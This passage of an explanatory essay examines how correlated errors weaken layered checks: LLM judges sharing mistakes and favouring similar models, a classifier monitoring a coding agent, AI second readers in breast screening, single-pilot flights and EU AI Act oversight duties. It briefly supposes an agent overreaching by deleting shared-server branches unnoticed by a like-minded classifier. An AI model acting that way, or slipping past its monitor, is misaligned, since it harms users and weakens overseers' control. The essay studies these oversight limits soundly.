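| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In every row, the second checker catches 90% of dangerous requests when tested alone. But it is there to catch the ones the first checker misses, and at a correlation of 0.5 it catches fewer than half of those. The pair also raises more false alarms than either checker alone, unless both stop the same harmless requests.

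Two checkers can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are easy to spot and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 82% of those. Each checker then misses 10% of dangerous requests overall. Even if they work separately, both miss 6.8% of dangerous requests, nearly all of them hard ones, which gives a correlation of 0.64 between their misses.

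### Why misses overlap

Language models share training text as well as a set of hard cases. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test in which models from four families answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their errors skewed in almost the same directions. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four families learned from, though comparing models after training cannot isolate the cause.

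Checkers may also lack the same information. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the output of commands, and a second model from another company would have the same blind spot if it received the same material.

Shared instructions can have a similar effect. If a company's written rules leave out a danger, every model that follows them closely may fail to flag it. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that one model's errors on different questions were correlated only when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

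Finally, one checker may see the other's reasoning and accept it instead of judging the action. This is why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore recommends comparing whole set-ups, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, rather than just the models.

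### Programmers who worked separately

The classic experiment on this question tested programs instead of checkers. Engineers had proposed that several teams separately write the same critical program and that the versions then vote, a method called N-version programming. Voting removes a mistake only if most versions don't make it. At the time of the experiment, the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its flaps.

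In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without conferring. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

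The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each had failed at the same rate but independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Versions from different universities often failed together, so the students' teachers probably weren't the cause. When the researchers asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers.

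Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that compilers and testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leave the ones programmers share. If the same is true of checkers, improving two of them separately could mostly remove the misses they don't share.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one small program and concludes only that calculations based on independence can overstate reliability. It doesn't claim that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never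 fail, because even one joint failure could take an impractically long time to appear.

AI coding agents have since repeated the exercise. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 working programs from different combinations of agent, model and programming language. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

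Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the failures behind the 387 average, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, probably because their members had made the same mistake. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting brought less than half of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

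### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
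| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that, even after allowing for this, the models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce.

Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose a second checker. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' ordinary writing had in common, beyond the characters it used. The pairs with the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a pair more reliable.

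Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

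Some shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is a small study in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic confidently gave some of the same wrong answers, and it lists flawed questions as one possible cause. If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error, which could make good models look more alike than they are.

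### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did this for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, and also found that mistakes were more similar between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture.

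The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The researchers also tested three Gemini models from Google and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table applies the joint-miss formula to averages, so its last two columns are approximate.

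| Pair of judges | Accuracy | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open-weight models | 66% each | 0.20 | 16% | 36% |
| Two of the six frontier models | 89% each | 0.44 | 5.5% | 11% |
| One frontier and one small open-weight model | 89% and 66% | 0.07 | 4.8% | 35% |

Two strong models are wrong together much less often than two weak ones because they make far fewer errors, even though their errors are more correlated. A strong model paired with a weak one makes slightly fewer joint errors than two strong models, but the pair disagrees on about a third of cases, and somebody has to settle each disagreement.

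Choosing a second judge from another company made little difference to how correlated the errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between the three Gemini models. A larger panel also provides less evidence than its size suggests. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth roughly n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent judges. By this measure, a panel of ten judges, made from the five open-weight models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5.

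Nobody has established why stronger models make more similar errors. This may be because they get only the hard questions wrong, as Knight and Leveson suggested for tested programs. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between frontier models' errors hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and different questions may be hard for strong models.

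People may differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from an earlier study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared errors also affect how one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama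 scored 51%.

A judge can favour a similar model without recognising it. If both would give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is different.

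Judges may favour a model because its style is familiar or because its answers really are better, a complication that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. To separate preference from quality, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not remove it.

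Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

These experiments suggest a possible weakness in auto mode, where the classifier and the agent it reviews are usually both Claude models. If the agent takes "clean up old branches" to include branches on the shared server, a classifier with similar training may interpret the request the same way. However, the experiments used exam questions and written answers, so they don't measure how auto mode judges commands.

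### What the testers added to auto mode

Anthropic has published enough figures from its study of 1,053 paid testers to calculate how much the commands a person misses overlap with those a model misses.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers approved 86.4% of all the commands. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have approved about 100 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they approved 110. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands that most needed a second checker.

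The correlation of 0.09 understates the overlap, because the misses of two checkers with very different miss rates cannot be strongly correlated. With these totals, the highest possible correlation is 0.14.

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so the tester would have added about half a percentage point. If the two had missed commands independently, the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%, so the gain is small mainly because the testers approved almost everything.

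A careful person would miss much less. The next table keeps auto mode's catch rate at 89.0% and varies the person's. The first two rates come from the volunteers who reviewed requests with a conventional prompt and with assembled evidence. The third is for a hypothetical reader who misses one dangerous command in 20.

| Person's catch rate | Combined, if misses are independent | Combined, with a correlation of 0.25 |
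|---|---|---|
| 45% | 93.9% | 90.0% |
| 76% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The volunteers judged different requests, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts. They also depend on how strongly a person's misses correlate with the software's, which can't be calculated from the testers' results. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will miss easy and hard commands alike. A careful reader will miss mostly hard commands, which the software may miss too, and that would make the careful reader's misses more correlated with the software's.

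On the other hand, users at work know what they meant, which should lower the correlation, particularly for actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them. The study could not show this effect because the testers' commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted.

The testers also judged commands without knowing auto mode's verdict. A user who gets a prompt after the software has allowed an action may assume it is safe and read less carefully. The estimate of what people add is based on six refusals among 116 commands, so even for testers like these the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. To measure what careful reviewers add, a company would have to test them on dangerous commands that its software had let through, not on ones it already blocks.

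## Replacing one of two people: breast screening readers and airline pilots

Breast screening reveals more than most work does about what two checkers both miss. If both readers of an X-ray overlook a tumour, it may grow until the woman notices a lump, and the later diagnosis is evidence about the earlier reading. Researchers have used such diagnoses to test what happens when software does part of the second reader's work. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one airline pilot in charge for long stretches, but a second pilot does several jobs besides checking, and serious failures are far rarer than cancers.

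### How two radiologists read a mammogram

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual Swedish procedure. Two radiologists each examine the mammogram without knowing the other's decision. If both consider it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further imaging. If the suspicion remains after that, she has a biopsy.

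Either reader can therefore raise an alarm, and the discussion removes most of the false ones. But the German programme, which used double reading, found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Software can be used in this process in several ways. It can replace the second reader, so that the software and one radiologist each judge every mammogram. It can sort mammograms by risk and send only the riskiest to two radiologists. It can also check mammograms that two radiologists have already passed and send any that look suspicious for discussion. This last use saves no work, so it does not help programmes short of radiologists.

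### Software as the second reader

Dembrower and colleagues' study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and a program from the South Korean company Lunit each judged every mammogram without seeing the others' verdicts. Any mammogram flagged by at least one of the three went to a discussion. The researchers could work out from this what each combination of readers would have found.

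| First readers | Women sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with software found 19 cancers that only the software had flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged. The net gain was 11 cancers detected, or 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Keeping the second radiologist as well would have found those 8 cancers, but it would also have led to 160 more recalls and added one reading for every woman, or about 7,000 readings for each additional cancer.

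The researchers had planned part of this gain. Before the study, they used older mammograms to choose a threshold at which one radiologist and the software would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The number of cancers such software catches therefore depends partly on its threshold, which a hospital can change, though catching more cancers also means more false alarms. The gain in practice was larger than the researchers had aimed for, and they warn that hospitals may need to recalibrate the software repeatedly.

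In discussion, the radiologists were sceptical of the software's alarms. Subtracting rows of the table shows that 1,898 women went to discussion only because of the software. The radiologists recalled 87 of them, or 5%, compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of those 87 had cancer, compared with 15% of the other recalled women. Chance could explain that difference, but it fits the researchers' suspicion that radiologists leaned towards dismissing an alarm when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. That would be the opposite of the error in the experiments on automation bias, where radiologists trusted software too much. It would also mean that the study underestimates what the software can find.

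Software alone would have found nearly as many cancers with about half as many recalls, but no doctor would have looked at 94% of the mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues say this raises questions about who is medically responsible, whether the public would accept the arrangement and how radiologists would train.

All these results come from one hospital, one make of X-ray machine and one program, and Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the same arrangement on 275,900 past cases from seven sites in two countries. The software and one reader did at least as well as two readers at every site. Human workload would have fallen by 30% to 45% rather than by half, because the software and the reader disagreed more often than two readers did, and a person had to settle each disagreement.

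### Why later cancers are a better test

ScreenTrustCAD could not count the cancers that all three readers missed, because the women who had them received the all-clear and had no biopsy. A study that counts only detected cancers therefore cannot show how often the readers miss the same cancers.

Counting detected cancers can also make a programme look better than it is. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A more sensitive programme finds more of these, and each counts as a success, even if the programme misses as many dangerous cancers as before.

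Interval cancers avoid both problems to some extent. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if the woman had no further screening. They include tumours that every reader missed, and most have grown enough to be noticed. ScreenTrustCAD cannot be used to compare them between combinations of readers, because all three readers assessed every woman's images and an alarm from any of them could change her care. A fair comparison needs two separate groups of women.

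Not every interval cancer is a reader's error, however. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists still found no sign of cancer in 69% of the cases, and the other 31% were potential misses.

### The MASAI trial

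The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial made that comparison in southwest Sweden. In 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to software-supported screening or ordinary double reading. After 19 exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

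The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the software group had 29% more cancers found at screening, no significant increase in false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The drop in readings implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had a single reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval cancer results two years after the detection results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

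| | Software-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that the software prevents interval cancers. The trial mainly tested whether the rate could be more than 20% higher with the software, and the result narrowly rules that out.

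Sensitivity did rise significantly, but this alone doesn't show that less got past the readers, because a programme can raise its sensitivity just by finding more cancers at screening. The rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the software group and about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If the interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to roughly 78%. The next screening may have caught some of the extra cancers, and some may never have done harm. The interval cancers in the software group did include fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these differences descriptively, without claiming they are more than chance.

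The limit of 18% also does not rule out a larger rise in misses. If only 31% of interval cancers are potential misses, as in the Swiss sample, an 18% rise in interval cancers could come from a rise of almost 60% in misses. This is a worst case, since the trial's best estimate was a fall in interval cancers, but it shows that even a trial of more than 100,000 women measures the checking function imprecisely.

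MASAI also changed two things at once, by giving radiologists prompts and removing the second reader from most examinations. The prompts may have helped radiologists find more cancers than were missed for lack of a second reader. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a study in which software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without removing a reader. The 8 cancers that only the second radiologist flagged in Stockholm suggest that a second person still adds a little. MASAI had no group with both prompts and two readers for every woman, so it cannot show how much the second readers it removed would have added.

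Norwegian data suggest that the second person may matter for cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. It gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers, which two people had already missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%) but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%).

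### The radiologists who remain

Neither Swedish study shows whether radiologists who work with the software get worse at reading mammograms without it. The published MASAI results compare two groups of women, not the same radiologists before and after they started using the software. If the same radiologists read for both groups, a loss of skill could have affected both and left the comparison unchanged.

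The Stockholm radiologists made their first judgments without seeing the software's, so they kept practising unaided. The comparison between the reading combinations changed little from quarter to quarter, but the study lasted only 14 months and nobody's workload fell. If a hospital replaced one of its two readers, its radiologists would have about half as many mammograms to practise on.

Risk sorting also changes what radiologists practise on. In MASAI, the examinations read by only one radiologist contained few cancers, and people tend to miss targets they rarely see. A radiologist who knows the software has rated an examination low risk may also search it less carefully.

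A hospital could track its radiologists' unaided performance by having them read a fixed set of mammograms without prompts before it introduces the software and again every year or two. The set would have to include cancers that the software misses. Until somebody does this over several years, the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy studies, which conflict and concern a different task.

### The second pilot's jobs

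European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes these rules, has considered two ways of relaxing them. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, which might follow later, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight.

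EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study the risks. Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined earlier research, industry interviews and a survey of pilots with two simulator experiments, one simulating an Airbus A320 and the other an A350. The researchers tested an arrangement in which one pilot was absent for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and catch up.

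The second pilot's most regular job is cross-checking, which catches slips such as a wrong setting. Rutten and colleagues think an aircraft system could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every task and decision. The lone pilot would have to check the rest of their own work, and a pilot who has misread a chart may well misread it again. Almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment raised concerns about the lack of cross-checking.

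A second pilot can also challenge a bad decision that the first pilot has carried out correctly. In the A350 simulator, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error emerged only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Software that checked whether the pilot had entered the chosen airport correctly would not have caught this mistake. This is a single case, however, and two pilots can also make the same mistake, as when neither co-pilot of Air France 447 identified the stall.

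Sharing the workload matters little on a quiet cruise, when lone pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. A complicated system failure could make the workload high, though crews varied a great deal. Pilots who anticipated trouble and woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited.

A pilot who has just been woken cannot immediately serve as a second pilot, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The procedure in the A350 experiment required the woken pilot to stay away from the controls for a fixed time, and most crews had difficulty following it. Several pilots called it unrealistic, particularly when the woken pilot was the captain. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has about 15 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

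In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and the experiment had few participants. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after the separation.

The last job is to take over if the other pilot collapses or falls asleep. In a 1971 simulator study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. A machine would have to match that. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids but may fail in poor light or with sunglasses, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. Cabin crew could instead look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment,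 the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average. Many cargo flights also have no cabin crew.

Flying alone may also make a lapse more likely. In 80% of the A320 crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Without a second pilot, there would be no colleague in the cockpit to notice that the remaining pilot was drowsy.

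### What EASA concluded

In June 2025, EASA concluded that with current cockpit designs, "an equivalent level of safety" between extended minimum-crew and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns were fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking, detecting incapacitation, and pilots' physical needs, such as using the toilet, which the lone pilot could not do for up to two and a half hours.

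The conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the pilot, but it does not report a measured increase in accident risk. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. A better cockpit could therefore change the conclusion for extended minimum-crew operations. Full single-pilot operations are harder to justify, because there would be no second pilot on board to wake if needed.

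Manufacturers and pilots' unions disagree about reducing crews, and both have a stake in the outcome. Airbus would sell the new aircraft, and the unions' members could lose jobs. Airbus has argued that its technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit" during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot compensate for the absence of one, and it doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks. IFALPA's position goes further than EASA's finding, which concerns current cockpits. The American union ALPA warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to reduce crews had not ended.

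Extended minimum-crew operations may save less money than either side implies. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from them unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. It now wants manufacturers to prove new technology in a "Smart Cockpit" with two pilots first. Testing with two pilots would show whether a monitoring system can spot a drowsy pilot as fast as a colleague does, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, including the cockpit.

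American regulators tightened their rules for some smaller jets the same month. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let some pilots fly alone in older Cessna Citation business jets whose certification requires two pilots. It ended these exemptions after finding falsified records and improper training, and because the jets had about twice the accident rate of Citation models approved for one pilot, according to AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*.

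The accident figures are weak evidence of what a second pilot adds, because both groups flew with one pilot. The difference could come from the aircraft, the poor training or how much people flew, since the FAA counted accidents per aircraft and not per flight hour. Operators' groups dispute the decision and have asked for the data. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that the FAA's administrator has since said he is open to alternatives that provide an equivalent level of safety.

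### Why the evidence differs

Swedish evidence on replacing a radiologist is better than any evidence on replacing a pilot, and software quality only partly explains the difference.

| | Second mammogram reader | Second pilot during the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Several cancers for every 1,000 women screened | Very few serious failures |
| Measure of what got through | Interval cancers | Accidents, which are too rare for a trial |
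| Time to correct an error | Usually days | Sometimes seconds |
| Human judgment that remains | At least one reader, and two people for doubtful cases | One pilot, until the other has woken and caught up |

Airlines would get far less feedback than breast screening programmes do. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, without stating the unit. If they mean per flight hour, such pilots would need to fly alone for about 93 million hours to produce 93 cases, the number of interval cancers in MASAI's control group. Most of those flights might still end safely because the autopilot kept the aircraft level until the other pilot arrived. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators and on measures such as how quickly a system notices an unresponsive pilot. These show whether one job is done, but not whether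 flights are as safe overall.

Breast screening allows more time than flying does to resolve a disagreement between a person and software. When the software's reading of a mammogram differs from a radiologist's, two people can look again the same week, and the safe choice is usually to recall the woman. When a warning system's airspeed differs from the pilot's, the pilot may have to resolve the conflict immediately, and every safe choice may require skill. Screening can therefore use software that raises many false alarms, provided that people have time to sort them out.

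The two proposals also leave different amounts of human judgment in place. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and a second radiologist read those the software rated riskiest, so the software never gave the all-clear by itself. A sleeping pilot isn't monitoring anything, so something else has to detect a problem and wake them before they can respond.

A coding agent's requests are like mammograms in that most can wait and there are enough of them for a large trial. But nobody keeps a register of damage discovered later. To get evidence like MASAI's, a company would have to randomly assign sessions to different kinds of review, then search all of them for harm, including those in which nobody raised an alarm.

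## What people must still do, and how to keep them able to do it

If such a trial found that software stops more dangerous commands than users do, a company could leave routine checking to the software. People would still have to decide what the software should treat as dangerous, when to stop using the agent, and who answers to the people the agent harms.

### The jobs that stay with people

Auto mode can refuse a command, but withdrawing the agent from a project is a bigger decision. Somebody has to weigh possible harm against lost work, and the fault may lie in the reviewing software itself. If that software decided whether to suspend itself, the company would be relying on judgment it had begun to doubt.

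Software can help revise the standard, for example by sorting complaints or drafting a new rule. But a rule about what agents may do also determines how much risk colleagues and customers bear for faster work, and the software bears none of that risk.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats setting the standard as a form of oversight in its own right. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every reply, but she would discover some harms too late if she only looked over general patterns now and then. So before the agent starts, she writes down rules, values and when it must consult her. She might let it decline invitations but require it to ask before telling a journalist about unpublished research. Afterwards she reads the records and amends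 the rules.

Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to stepping in during the work. It can fail if she writes poor rules, if the system's version of them differs from what she meant, if the agent breaks them, or if she overlooks the breach afterwards. Poor rules are a real danger, since the participants in Yan's experiment who wrote theirs in advance blocked the fewest bad actions. Reading the records is also monitoring, so someone who reads thousands of uneventful entries may miss the rare bad one.

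Baum and colleagues argue that the research leader must answer for harm her agent causes even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Software can record what happened, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation or compensation.

European law is also making it easier to hold companies liable. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive includes duties to disclose evidence. In some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise.

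### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of an overseer's jobs a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A coding agent that tidies up branches would not normally be classed as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that "natural persons" (humans, not companies or machines) be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable these overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

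| What overseers must be able to do | What can make it hard |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | People often miss rare problems |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | A prompt may show a command but not its effect |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible |
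| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | An aircraft in flight has no such state |

The AI Act only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still show it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does too little to address design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also examines how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness.

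Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

An automated reviewer could carry out much of the oversight Article 14 requires, but it could not satisfy the article by itself, because the article gives the overseer's role to natural persons throughout. The article lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that it requires a human who can override the system but does not require that person to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) likewise argues that overseers need not take part in every decision as long as they can intervene. On this reading,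 software could approve an agent's routine actions while a trained person monitored the whole system and had the power to stop it. A company that removed that person would breach the article even if the software never made a mistake.

The article requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification by a remote biometric system, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. Software cannot take the place of either person, a substitution that hospitals have tried in breast screening. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

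Agents make even the lenient reading hard to put into practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse an agent's actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the article as requiring oversight suited to each situation, and argues that no existing infrastructure for controlling running agents provides this. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a well-structured log can serve as evidence of oversight but does not fulfil the duty. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic and think that rules set in advance are compatible with Article 14, provided they state when a person must step in. These are scholars' interpretations of an article that does not yet apply, so no court has ruled on a breach of it.

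The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
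| Systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system introduced in November 2027 without complying with either article, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

### Green's objection to required oversight

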